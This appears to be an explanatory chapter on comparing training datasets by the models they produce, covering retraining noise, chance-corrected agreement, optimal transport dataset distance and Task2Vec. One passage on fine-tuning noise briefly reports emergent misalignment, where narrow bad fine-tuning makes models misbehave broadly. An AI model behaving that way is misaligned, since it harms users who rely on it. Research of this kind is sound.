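# Measuring the similarity of training datasets by the models they produce

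## What it means for two datasets to produce similar models

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples in a dataset, so a different dataset usually produces a different model. Measures of dataset similarity quantify how much two datasets have in common. Researchers use them to select training data and to estimate whether training on one task will help with another. A harder use is predicting, before training, how a change in the data will change the model's behaviour.

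If one person labels 100 pictures of simple coloured shapes by shape and another labels the same pictures by colour, any comparison of the images alone gives a distance of zero. But a model trained on the first set outputs "square" for a new red square, while a model trained on the second outputs "red". In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a large, real dataset relabelled in this way.

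The example is artificial, but the problem it shows is common. Sun, Zhang and Watkins (2026) point out in *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* that most existing measures for labelled data compare only the inputs, so two datasets can look alike and still pose different tasks. Comparing the labels as well solves the problem in this example but not in general, because the trained model depends on more than the data.

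### From a dataset to a distribution of models

A dataset here is a finite list of training examples, which may be images with labels, plain texts, or prompts with responses. The learner is everything else that determines the trained model: the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the training settings and the random seed. The architecture also limits which functions training can reach, and the set of these functions is called the hypothesis class. If $A$ is the learner and $S$ is the dataset, training maps $S$ to a model $A(S)$.

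With a fixed seed, a dataset produces one model, but the choice of seed is arbitrary. It is more useful to consider the distribution of models the dataset produces as the seed varies, where each training run is a single draw. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) builds on this view. If someone removes some examples, retrains and gets a different model, the missing examples may be the reason, or the new run may simply be another draw from the same distribution.

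Comparing two datasets by their models therefore means comparing two distributions, for example by their average output, the variance between runs, or the Wasserstein distance (the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other). The choice of measure can change which training example counts as most influential. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the example with the largest effect on the average was different from the one with the largest Wasserstein effect. Removing the latter changed the average only modestly but sharply increased the disagreement between runs.

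*MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's outputs back to its training examples, divides model development into three steps: choosing the data, running the learning algorithm, and evaluating the model. Prediction means estimating the evaluation result from the choice of data without running the learning algorithm.

For language models, the middle step has several stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or it can use LoRA, which freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition, $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The size of the addition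 is set by the rank, which is the inner dimension $B$ and $A$ share. Alignment experiments usually compare fine-tuning datasets, so the two models start from the same pretrained weights and share most of their training history.

### Behaviour distance

Fix a set of test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The behaviour distance between two models $f$ and $g$ is how much their outputs differ on those inputs. The simplest version is the share of inputs on which their answers differ:

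$$d(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)\,\}$$

Counting how often two models choose the same option ignores their confidence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives the example of two models that assign probabilities [0.49, 0.51] and [0.51, 0.49] to the same two options. Their predictions are almost identical, but they count as disagreeing because their top choices differ. Two models that assign [0.99, 0.01] and [0.51, 0.49] count as fully agreeing, even though one is nearly certain and the other is almost evenly split.

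The usual remedy is to compare the output probabilities using a divergence, most often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$. It is zero when the two distributions match. Its value depends on which model comes first, so many researchers average the two directions. The average is about 0.0008 for the near-identical pair and about 1.09 for the other pair, so it correctly ranks the near-identical pair as more similar.

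The share of differing answers is nearly useless for comparing models that write free text, because two long replies almost never match word for word. Researchers instead compare token probabilities, or score each reply for a property, such as whether it refuses a request, and compare the scores.

Another family of measures, of which centred kernel alignment is the best known, compares activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), calls this representational similarity, and calls similarity between outputs functional similarity. If two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models can produce the same outputs through quite different activations. Klabunde and colleagues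 conclude that in general the two kinds of score need not correlate.

Two models may agree on almost all easy inputs but differ on unusual ones, so a behaviour distance means little unless the test set is specified.

### Retraining noise

Two models trained on the same data can still make different predictions. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier several times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Every run reached about 91.7% accuracy, yet any two runs disagreed on about 8% of the test images. Near-ties do not explain this disagreement, because a measure that uses the full output probabilities put it at about 9%.

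Retraining noise is the behaviour distance between models trained on the same data with different seeds, and it is the baseline for any comparison of datasets. Suppose reruns on the same data agree on 92% of inputs, and runs on two different datasets agree on 90%. The retraining noise is 8%, so the change of data explains only about two of the ten percentage points of disagreement between the runs on different datasets.

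The subtraction has an exact meaning. For one test input, let $p_k$ be the share of runs on the first dataset that give answer $k$, and $q_k$ the share on the second. Two runs on the first dataset disagree with probability $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, two runs on the second with probability $1-\sum_k q_k^2$, and one run from each with probability $1-\sum_k p_k q_k$. Subtract the average of the two same-data rates from the mixed rate and what remains is

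$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

Excess disagreement is zero exactly when both datasets give the same distribution of answers, and it grows with the square of the shift between them, so small shifts add little. If 60% of runs answer "cat" on an input with one dataset and 40% do with the other, that input adds only 0.04, even though the majority answer may have changed. Excess disagreement of two percentage points can therefore include small shifts on many inputs.

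Fixing the random seed reduces disagreement between runs but does not always eliminate it. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues gave every run the same starting weights, disagreement fell to about 5.7%. Fixing only the order of the data left it near 7.9%. Fixing both brought it to zero on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, where most training happens, 3.7% remained because the hardware is not fully deterministic. Fixing only one source of randomness also does little to reduce the variation in scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that in full-length CIFAR-10 training, any single source of randomness is enough to produce the full run-to-run variance in accuracy. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied,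 and 0.0076 or 0.0072 when only one of them did.

The floor also depends on the test inputs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the expected KL divergence between small language models that differed only in seed. Early in training, the runs diverge for a while even as each gets better at predicting text. The larger models later converge again, but the smallest do not. The runs agree most on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions, and less on rare tokens, nouns and verbs. A test set full of names and technical terms will therefore tend to have a higher floor than one that tests grammar.

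A comparison that uses one training run per dataset may happen to include an atypical run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) covers fifty pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and reports mostly consistent training with a few outliers.

Fine-tuning on the same data can also produce different models from run to run, even though the pretrained weights are shared. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when only LoRA's random initialization and the data order changed, the spread between runs of one recipe was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. In alignment experiments, this noise can determine whether an effect appears at all. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly, appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of the 12 open-source models in *Overtrained,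 Not Misaligned* (2026). A single run per model would therefore be a poor guide to what such a dataset does.

### How accuracy inflates agreement

When each question has one correct answer, two accurate models often agree regardless of their training data, because they can disagree only on inputs where at least one of them is wrong. If both have accuracy $x$, their errors together cover at most a fraction $2(1-x)$ of the inputs, so they agree on at least a fraction $\max(2x-1,\,0)$. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) note this bound in *Generative Modeling of Weights*. Two models with 90% accuracy must therefore agree on at least 80% of inputs, and two with 60% accuracy on at least 20%.

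The bound describes the worst case, in which the two models never make a mistake on the same input. Unrelated mistakes are a more natural baseline. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right on 81% of inputs, and for two models at 50% the figure is 25%. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}},$$

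which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for perfect agreement. Their own version, CAPA, works from output probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Two CIFAR-10 models with 91.7% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 84% of images. After correcting for this chance agreement, the observed 92% is only halfway from chance to perfect agreement, a score of about 0.5. Agreement of 90% would score 0.37, so the correction makes the two-point gap look larger.

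The contrast is starker in Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. Reruns agreed on 98% of answers for SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, and on about 68% for COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. Average accuracy was 96% and 73%, respectively. After the correction, agreement is nearly 0.8 on SST-2 but roughly 0.2 on COPA, which means that models trained on the same COPA data agree on individual inputs not much more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

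### What a measure can predict

"This measure predicts the effect of the data" can be a claim about transfer, about a score or about behaviour.

Transfer is how much training on one dataset helps a model learn another. The Cross-Learning Score of Sun and colleagues gets at this by training a model on each dataset and testing it on the other. If $e_{s\to t}$ is the error on dataset $t$ of a model trained on $s$, and $e_t$ is the error of a model trained on $t$ itself, the score is

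$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(e_{s\to t}-e_t)+(e_{t\to s}-e_s)\right].$$

A low score means that each model does nearly as well on the other dataset as the model trained on that dataset. The framework then sorts candidate datasets into zones of positive, ambiguous and negative transfer. Computing the score requires training models on both datasets, so it saves effort only where models that take little compute to train can stand in for the one that takes a lot.

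A score is a single number for one trained model, such as its accuracy on a benchmark. Scores vary much less between training runs than individual answers do. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a language model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks. These close averages are little evidence that the models gave the same answers. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) trained pairs of classifiers on random resamples of the same data, for nine chemistry datasets. Within a pair, accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, while the predicted label differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases. A measure could therefore predict the accuracies almost perfectly without helping to predict which molecules change label.

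Similarity of behaviour is the strictest target, and neither of the others implies it. Two models that each get half of a yes/no test right may disagree on every question. Transfer doesn't imply similar behaviour either. A network that learns to name shapes also learns to separate an object from its background, which may well help it learn to name colours, but the shape model and the colour model still give different answers to every picture.

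### How to test a prediction

The test is whether, across many pairs of datasets, the distance between the datasets correlates with the behaviour distance between the models trained on them. Running it takes a lot of compute because it requires training models on both datasets in every pair.

A correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together across pairs of datasets, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary (Pearson) version measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while a rank correlation measures only how well the two quantities agree on the order of the pairs. $R^2$ is more demanding because it requires a predicted value for each pair. It is the share of squared error that the predictions remove, compared with always guessing the mean. On pairs not used to fit the predictor, $R^2$ can fall below zero, which means that guessing the mean would have been better.

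A similarity measure should be judged on held-out pairs of datasets. Twenty datasets make 190 pairs, but each dataset appears in 19 of them, so a random split of the pairs puts the same datasets on both sides. Holding out whole datasets is safer. The choice of pairs also matters, because nearly any measure will show a respectable correlation if a few of the pairs are very dissimilar, such as legal contracts and chess games.

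Retraining noise also limits how well a dataset measure can predict behaviour distance. If 40% of the variance in measured behaviour distance comes from the choice of random seeds, no measure computed from the datasets alone can be expected to exceed an $R^2$ of 0.6. Averaging over more seeds raises this limit but requires more training.

A correlation can also come from a third factor, and accuracy is the obvious candidate. Goel and colleagues tested whether language models that grade other models' answers favour models similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and grade averaged 0.84, but it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader, when they held the graded model's accuracy constant. Accuracy therefore explained a good part of the original correlation, but not all of it. Accuracy can also inflate the correlation between a dataset measure and model similarity.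 This happens if the measure picks up which datasets are large and clean enough to produce accurate models, since accurate models agree with one another anyway.

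## Optimal transport dataset distance

The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) is the least total cost of moving the examples of one labelled dataset onto the examples of another. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, wanted a distance that requires no training, does not depend on a particular model, and works even when the datasets share no labels, as with digits and clothing.

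### The cost of moving points

Optimal transport treats a dataset as a set of weights placed at the positions of its examples. Moving weight has a cost that grows with distance, and the problem is to turn one arrangement into the other at the lowest total cost. Suppose two weights of one half lie at 0 and 1 and must end up at 0 and 4, and the cost per unit of weight is the squared distance. Leaving the first in place and moving the second from 1 to 4 has a cost of $(0+9)/2 = 4.5$. Moving the first to 4 and the second to 0 has a cost of $(16+1)/2 = 8.5$, so the optimal cost is 4.5.

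A coupling is a table $\pi$ in which the entry $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight that travels from point $i$ to point $j$. Each row adds up to the weight at its starting point and each column to the weight required at its destination. A point can split its weight among several destinations, so the two datasets can have different sizes. If $c_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit of weight from $i$ to $j$, the optimal cost is

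$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, c_{ij}.$$

When the cost is distance raised to the power $p$, the $p$-th root of this minimum is the Wasserstein distance $W_p$. In the example, $W_2^2 = 4.5$.

### Labels as distributions

Moving a labelled example means changing its input and its label, so we need a distance between inputs and a distance between labels. Straight-line distance usually works for inputs, but there is no obvious distance between labels such as the digit "7" and "sandal".

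Alvarez-Melis and Fusi replace each label $y$ with $\alpha_y$, the distribution of inputs that carry it. "7" becomes a cloud of images of sevens and "sandal" a cloud of images of sandals, and optimal transport can measure the distance between two clouds. The cost of turning one labelled example into another is then

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)^p = d(x,x')^p + W_p^p(\alpha_y, \alpha_{y'}),$$

and the distance between datasets $A$ and $B$ comes from a second transport problem, which uses this cost:

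$$\mathrm{OTDD}(A,B) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, d(z_i, z'_j)^p,$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the labelled examples of $A$ and $B$. (Some versions take the $p$-th root at the end, which doesn't change the order of the distances.)

This handles the coloured shapes from the previous section, giving a positive distance because the cloud of squares differs from the cloud of red shapes.

### A worked example

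Let $A$ and $B$ both contain the points 0, 1, 4 and 5. $A$ puts 0 and 1 in one class and 4 and 5 in the other, while $B$ groups 0 with 4 and 1 with 5. With squared costs, the class {0,1} is 4.5 away from {0,4}, as calculated above, and $(1+16)/2 = 8.5$ away from {1,5}. By symmetry, {4,5} is 8.5 away from {0,4} and 4.5 away from {1,5}. If every point stays where it is, only the labels cost anything:

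| Point | Class in $A$ | Class in $B$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0,1} | {0,4} | 4.5 |
| 1 | {0,1} | {1,5} | 8.5 |
| 4 | {4,5} | {0,4} | 8.5 |
| 5 | {4,5} | {1,5} | 4.5 |

Each point has a weight of one quarter, so the total is $(4.5+8.5+8.5+4.5)/4 = 6.5$. No other coupling gives a lower total. For instance, exchanging 0 and 1 raises their combined cost from 13 to 15.

Suppose the inputs {0,1} are labeled "low" and {4,5} "high" in $A$, and $A'$ is the same dataset with the two names swapped. Each point still shares its label with the same inputs (0 with 1, for example), so matching every point to itself gives a distance of zero between $A$ and $A'$. Yet a classifier that fits $A$ and one that fits $A'$ disagree on every input.

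If $B$ calls {0,4} "low" and {1,5} "high", classifiers that fit $A$ and $B$ disagree only on 1 and 4, half of the inputs. So the pair of datasets at distance 6.5 produces more similar classifiers than the pair at distance zero. This can also happen with larger datasets. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi prove that OTDD is a proper distance between distributions over pairs of an input and a label *distribution*, and these pairs don't include the label's name.

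Partial swaps behave just as oddly. Suppose the inputs form two tight clusters of equal size, a distance $D$ apart, with one class in each, and someone flips a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of the labels in both clusters. Again it is cheapest to leave every point in place. A share $1-f$ of the points keep their label's name, but a fraction $f$ of that label's inputs now lies in the other cluster, which costs $fD^2$. For the remaining share $f$, the cost is $(1-f)D^2$. With squared costs, the distance from the original dataset is therefore

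$$2f(1-f)D^2.$$

Flipping 10% or 90% of the labels gives the same value, $0.18D^2$, while flipping half gives $0.5D^2$. A model that learns the majority label in each cluster would be unaffected by the 10% flip, but its predictions would all be reversed by the 90% flip.

OTDD is therefore poorly suited to comparing datasets that differ only in which answers are labeled correct. Examples include a set of replies marked "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and a copy with every mark reversed, or a set of DPO pairs and a copy with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Training on the reversed data pushes the model in the opposite direction, but if the marks serve as labels, the distance between the two datasets is zero. When both datasets use the same label names with the same meanings, one fix is to add a penalty for matching examples whose label names differ. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi mention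 that prior knowledge about labels could be used to set such a penalty, but they designed OTDD for cases without that knowledge.

### The Gaussian shortcut

Exact OTDD is slow to compute because it contains transport problems within a transport problem. Two datasets with $n$ examples each form $n^2$ pairs, and comparing the labels of one pair exactly can take on the order of $n^3 \log n$ steps when the classes are large, so the worst case is on the order of $n^5 \log n$ steps. Computing each label-to-label distance once and storing it avoids repeated work, but each distance between large classes is still slow to compute.

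The shortcut is to replace each cloud $\alpha_y$ with a Gaussian that has the same mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance between two Gaussians has a closed formula:

$$W_2^2 = \|\mu-\mu'\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma+\Sigma'-2\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma'\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

In one dimension this is $(\mu-\mu')^2 + (\sigma-\sigma')^2$. The classes {0,1} and {0,4} have means 0.5 and 2 and standard deviations 0.5 and 2, so the formula gives $2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5$, which is exact in this case.

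In general the shortcut gives a lower bound, because it treats two clouds with the same mean and covariance but different shapes as identical. On samples of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found the bound remarkably tight, particularly for larger samples. The shortcut reduces the time for the pairwise comparisons to the order of $n^2d + d^3$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates per input. The $d^3$ term is manageable for small images but not for large ones, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates. The outer transport problem must still be solved, but the Sinkhorn algorithm speeds this up by finding an approximate, slightly blurred coupling.

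### Transfer experiments

The evidence for OTDD comes from transfer learning experiments. In the first, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used five sets of small greyscale images: MNIST and USPS (digits), EMNIST (letters), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, on a source dataset, froze its convolutional layers and fine-tuned the last three layers on a target dataset. They then measured the relative reduction in test error, as a percentage, compared with no pretraining. They repeated this ten times for each pair of datasets, with different random seeds.

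Two further experiments kept the target dataset fixed and altered the source. One rotated or cropped MNIST digits before transfer to USPS, and the other changed the colours and brightness of Tiny-ImageNet photographs before transfer to CIFAR-10. The fourth experiment used seven text-classification datasets, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and product reviews. It fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on all of the source dataset and then on only 100 examples per class of the target.

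| Experiment | Network | Correlation of distance with benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 source–target pairs of small-image datasets | LeNet-5 | −0.59 |
| 11 versions of MNIST → USPS | LeNet-5 | −0.85 |
| Altered Tiny-ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | −0.74 |
| 42 source–target pairs of text datasets | BERT | −0.59 |

The negative signs are expected, since a more distant source should help less. Surprisingly, the nearest dataset to MNIST by OTDD is EMNIST, which contains letters, rather than USPS, which contains digits. EMNIST was also the best source for MNIST.

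These correlations are respectable, but there are reasons to discount them. The 16 pairs come from only five datasets, so they are far from independent, and the reported p-value of 0.02 is probably too low. In the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, the accuracies being ranked span roughly two percentage points. According to the first version of the paper, pairs whose accuracy varied too much were discarded, which removes the cases where retraining noise would have hidden the relation. OTDD also gives the same distance whether MNIST or EMNIST is the source, even though transfer is not symmetric.

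The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* also asked for comparisons with simpler distances, such as the distance between class averages, and for some theory connecting the paper's distance to performance. One asked how to weigh the input cost against the label cost, since the two might differ by orders of magnitude. After the authors replied, that reviewer wrote that, according to the authors, dropping the input cost made no difference to performance. The published paper, however, calls information from both inputs and labels crucial to the strength of the correlation.

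The larger limitation is that all four experiments measure ease of transfer. They fine-tune every network on the target's labels and report its accuracy on those labels. No experiment compares the outputs of a model trained on the source with those of a model trained on the target. For transfer, OTDD is right to ignore label names. A network pretrained on $A'$ has already learned to separate the two groups in $A$, so fine-tuning only has to swap its outputs. A distance of zero is therefore a sensible prediction of transfer, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of whether models trained on $A$ and $A'$ behave alike.

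### Faster versions

On a line, optimal transport is easy: sort both sets of points and match them in order. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, use this to avoid the expensive problem altogether. Their sliced version, s-OTDD, works as follows:

1. Project all inputs onto a random direction, so that each becomes a single number.
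2. Summarise each class by several moments of its projected inputs, meaning averages of their powers, scaled to keep the high powers from exploding.
3. Combine an example's own number with the moments of its class, using random weights, to get one number per labelled example.
4. Sort the numbers from both datasets, compute the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, and average over many random draws, typically 10,000.

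The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of examples and does not depend on the number of classes. On a machine with 128 GB of memory, the other distances that Nguyen and colleagues tested ran out of memory on datasets above about 30,000 examples, while the sliced version ran on the full sets. The calculation still does not use label names, so the distance between $A$ and $A'$ remains zero.

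Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the transfer experiments. On the small-image datasets, the rank correlation between distance and lost accuracy was about 0.4 for both the sliced and exact versions. The sign is positive because the outcome is a loss. This correlation is clearly weaker than the original paper's 0.59, although the outcome measure was slightly different. On text, both versions had an ordinary correlation of 0.48, and the sliced one took about a tenth of the time. With altered Tiny-ImageNet as the source, the correlation was −0.74 for the sliced version and −0.70 for the exact one. The sliced version used ten times as many examples but took about 53,000 seconds, compared with 74,000 for the exact one.

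Speed matters even more when a program must compute the distance repeatedly. *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2021) transforms one labelled dataset into another by moving its points in small steps, each of which reduces the OTDD. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) reports that moving MNIST towards Fashion-MNIST this way, with ten examples per class, took 2,294 seconds with OTDD and about 14 seconds with the sliced version.

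Another fast substitute, from *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025), follows exact OTDD more closely than s-OTDD does on random splits of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This does not necessarily make it better at predicting what models will do.

*Magnitude Distance* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026) does not use optimal transport. It compares the "effective size" of two point sets with that of their union, using an adjustable scale that keeps the distance informative in high dimensions. The distance ignores labels, so the coloured shapes are again at distance zero.

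### Independence from the model

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi deliberately designed their distance to be independent of any learner. They object that most alternatives depend on a particular model and require training it on every dataset. Task2Vec, for example, describes datasets through a probe network, so the result depends on how that network was trained. Discrepancy distances depend on a chosen hypothesis class and are often hard to compute. A distance based on the data alone takes less computation and can be used before choosing a model.

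The drawback is that OTDD gives one number for each pair of datasets, while the appropriate number depends on the learner. In the earlier example, with the classes of $A$ and $B$ called "low" and "high", a flexible learner fits both datasets perfectly, and its two models disagree on half of the inputs. A learner restricted to a single cut-off, with one label on each side, can fit $A$ but not $B$. It gets at most three of the four points in $B$ right, by cutting between 0 and 1 or between 4 and 5. Either way, the resulting model differs from the model for $A$ on one input in four. The OTDD is 6.5 for both learners.

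The distance can also depend on a model, because it depends on the space in which the inputs lie. Small images can use their pixels as coordinates, but text must first be embedded by a network. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi used BERT to embed each sentence in their text experiments. If an embedding places correct answers very close to subtly wrong ones, the OTDD between a dataset of correct answers and a dataset of subtly wrong ones will be small.

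Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026) show in *RADAR* how much the choice of network used to extract features can matter. They added auxiliary data to a target dataset, trained a small classifier on frozen features, and checked how well various measures ranked the additions by the accuracy gained. Their baseline was the distance between the datasets' average feature vectors. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, the sliced OTDD's rank correlation was 0.11 worse than the baseline's with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, but 0.25 better with features from DINOv3, which was trained on images alone.

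The sliced distance did worse than the baseline, a distance between two averages, in seven of ten combinations of dataset and network, including all four on text. Cadet and colleagues were promoting a rival measure, and their datasets all shared the same labels, so OTDD could not benefit from being able to match unrelated labels. Even so, the baseline is the kind of simple comparison that the NeurIPS reviewers had asked for.

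## Task2Vec: comparing datasets by the weights they depend on

Task2Vec describes a dataset by the parts of a trained network that matter for predicting the dataset's labels. Two datasets are close if they depend on the same parts. Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *TASK2VEC* to compare image-classification tasks. Unlike OTDD, which was designed to avoid relying on a model, Task2Vec deliberately passes every dataset through the same fixed, pretrained network, called the probe network.

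### Fisher information

A classifier with weights $w$ gives each label $y$ a probability $p_w(y|x)$ for an input $x$. If the weights change by a small amount $\delta$, the probabilities move too. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions, averaged over the dataset's inputs, is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. For a dataset with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its entry for a pair of weights $w_j$ and $w_k$ is

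$$F_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p_w(y|x_i)\,\frac{\partial \log p_w(y|x_i)}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{\partial \log p_w(y|x_i)}{\partial w_k}.$$

The diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight. The larger the entry, the more a small change to the weight changes the predictions.

The labels $y$ in this formula come from the model's predictions, so the dataset's labels matter only through their effect on the weights during training. In the simplest classifier, with one weight and one input feature $z$, the Fisher information is the average of $p(1-p)z^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%, so inputs near the boundary between classes dominate the average.

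### From a dataset to a vector

The method has four steps:

1. Take a probe network. Achille and colleagues mostly used ResNet-34, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs.
2. Give it a new last layer and train only that layer on the dataset. All other weights stay fixed, so each entry refers to the same weight for every dataset.
3. Compute the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for the fixed weights. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which for 20 million weights would mean 400 trillion entries.
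4. Average the diagonal within each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern across the image.

The result has one number per filter, however many examples or classes the dataset contains. Direct estimates of Fisher information are noisy for small datasets, so Achille and colleagues instead add random noise to the weights and learn how much each filter tolerates before the predictions get worse. A filter that tolerates little noise has high Fisher information. For a trivial task, or one with too few examples, the vector falls back to a default called the "trivial embedding".

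The distance between two vectors $F_a$ and $F_b$ is

$$d_{\text{sym}}(F_a,F_b) = d_{\cos}\!\left(\frac{F_a}{F_a+F_b},\,\frac{F_b}{F_a+F_b}\right),$$

where the division is entry by entry and $d_{\cos}$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

Suppose the probe has three weights, each in its own filter. The first separates objects from backgrounds, the second responds to outlines and the third to hue. For the coloured shapes from the first section, the Fisher values might be $(100, 3, 1)$ with shape labels and $(100, 1, 3)$ with colour labels. Changing the first weight by 0.01 moves the predictions by $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.005$ with either set of labels. The same change to the second weight moves them by only 0.00015 with shape labels.

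The ordinary cosine distance between these vectors is 0.0004, because the first weight's entry is much larger than the other two. Dividing each entry by its sum across the two vectors gives $(0.5, 0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.25, 0.75)$, and the distance between the two tasks rises to $1 - 0.625/0.875 \approx 0.29$, even though they share the same pictures.

A harder task whose Fisher values are all twice as large, say $(200, 6, 2)$, is at distance zero from the first. So is a dataset that swaps the names "square" and "circle", because the retrained last layer swaps its outputs and the predictions remain exactly as sensitive to every other weight. Achille and colleagues list this invariance among the method's useful properties, and it does help with transfer. But it makes Task2Vec, like OTDD, less suited to predicting behaviour, since models trained on the two datasets would name the same shape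 differently.

### Recovering known relations

Achille and colleagues embedded 1,460 tasks, of which 232 involved telling apart species within a biological group and 1,228 involved recognising an attribute of clothing, such as colour or material. On the species tasks, Task2Vec distances broadly followed the taxonomic tree, although the evidence is a set of plots rather than a correlation coefficient. Some mismatch is expected, since closely related species may need quite different features to tell them apart.

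The clothing tasks are the better test because many of them share the same images and differ only in their labels. A baseline that averaged the probe's activations put the tasks from one clothing dataset into a single cluster. Task2Vec separated them and placed "jeans" near "denim" and "ripped".

### Choosing a feature extractor

As a practical test, Achille and colleagues used Task2Vec to choose a feature extractor, a network whose last layer is retrained for a new task. The candidates were "experts", copies of ResNet-34 fine-tuned on particular tasks. They trained a classifier for every combination of expert and task to find the best expert for each task, then measured how much higher the error was when the expert was chosen by rules that need less computation.

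| Selection rule | 50 species tasks | Mixed species and clothing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert (actual error) | 31.2% | 22.9% |
| Random expert | +60% | +112% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | +30% | +76% |
| Task2Vec, symmetric distance | +43% | +40% |
| Task2Vec, asymmetric distance | +10% | +29% |
| Model2Vec | +7% | +28% |

The increases are relative, so +10% on the species tasks means an error of about 34%. On those tasks, choosing an expert by the symmetric distance did worse than always using the ImageNet network. The nearest expert had often been trained on a task too simple for it to learn much.

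The asymmetric version gives credit for complexity:

$$d_{\text{asym}}(a\to b) = d_{\text{sym}}(a,b) - \alpha\, d_{\text{sym}}(a,t_0),$$

where $t_0$ is the trivial embedding and $\alpha = 0.15$. If one source is 0.20 from the target and 0.10 from the trivial embedding, it scores 0.185. A source that is further from the target, at 0.25, but 0.60 from the trivial embedding scores 0.16 and wins.

Transfer is asymmetric because a network trained on a broad task learns features it can reuse on a narrow one, but training on the narrow task may not produce the features the broad one needs. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, measured how far a network's weights move during fine-tuning. The path length was 554 from MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs and 21 in the other direction. The Task2Vec distance, which is symmetric, was 0.149 both ways.

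The correction is crude because reversing source and target changes the score only by $\alpha$ times the difference in complexity, so the more complex task in any pair is always rated the better source. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) defines a more principled asymmetric distance as the extra information needed to learn the second dataset after the first. This distance is zero if the first dataset already contains the second, but it can be large in the reverse direction.

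None of this asymmetry carries over to behaviour. The share of inputs on which two models disagree is the same whichever model comes first.

### Ranking source tasks for language models

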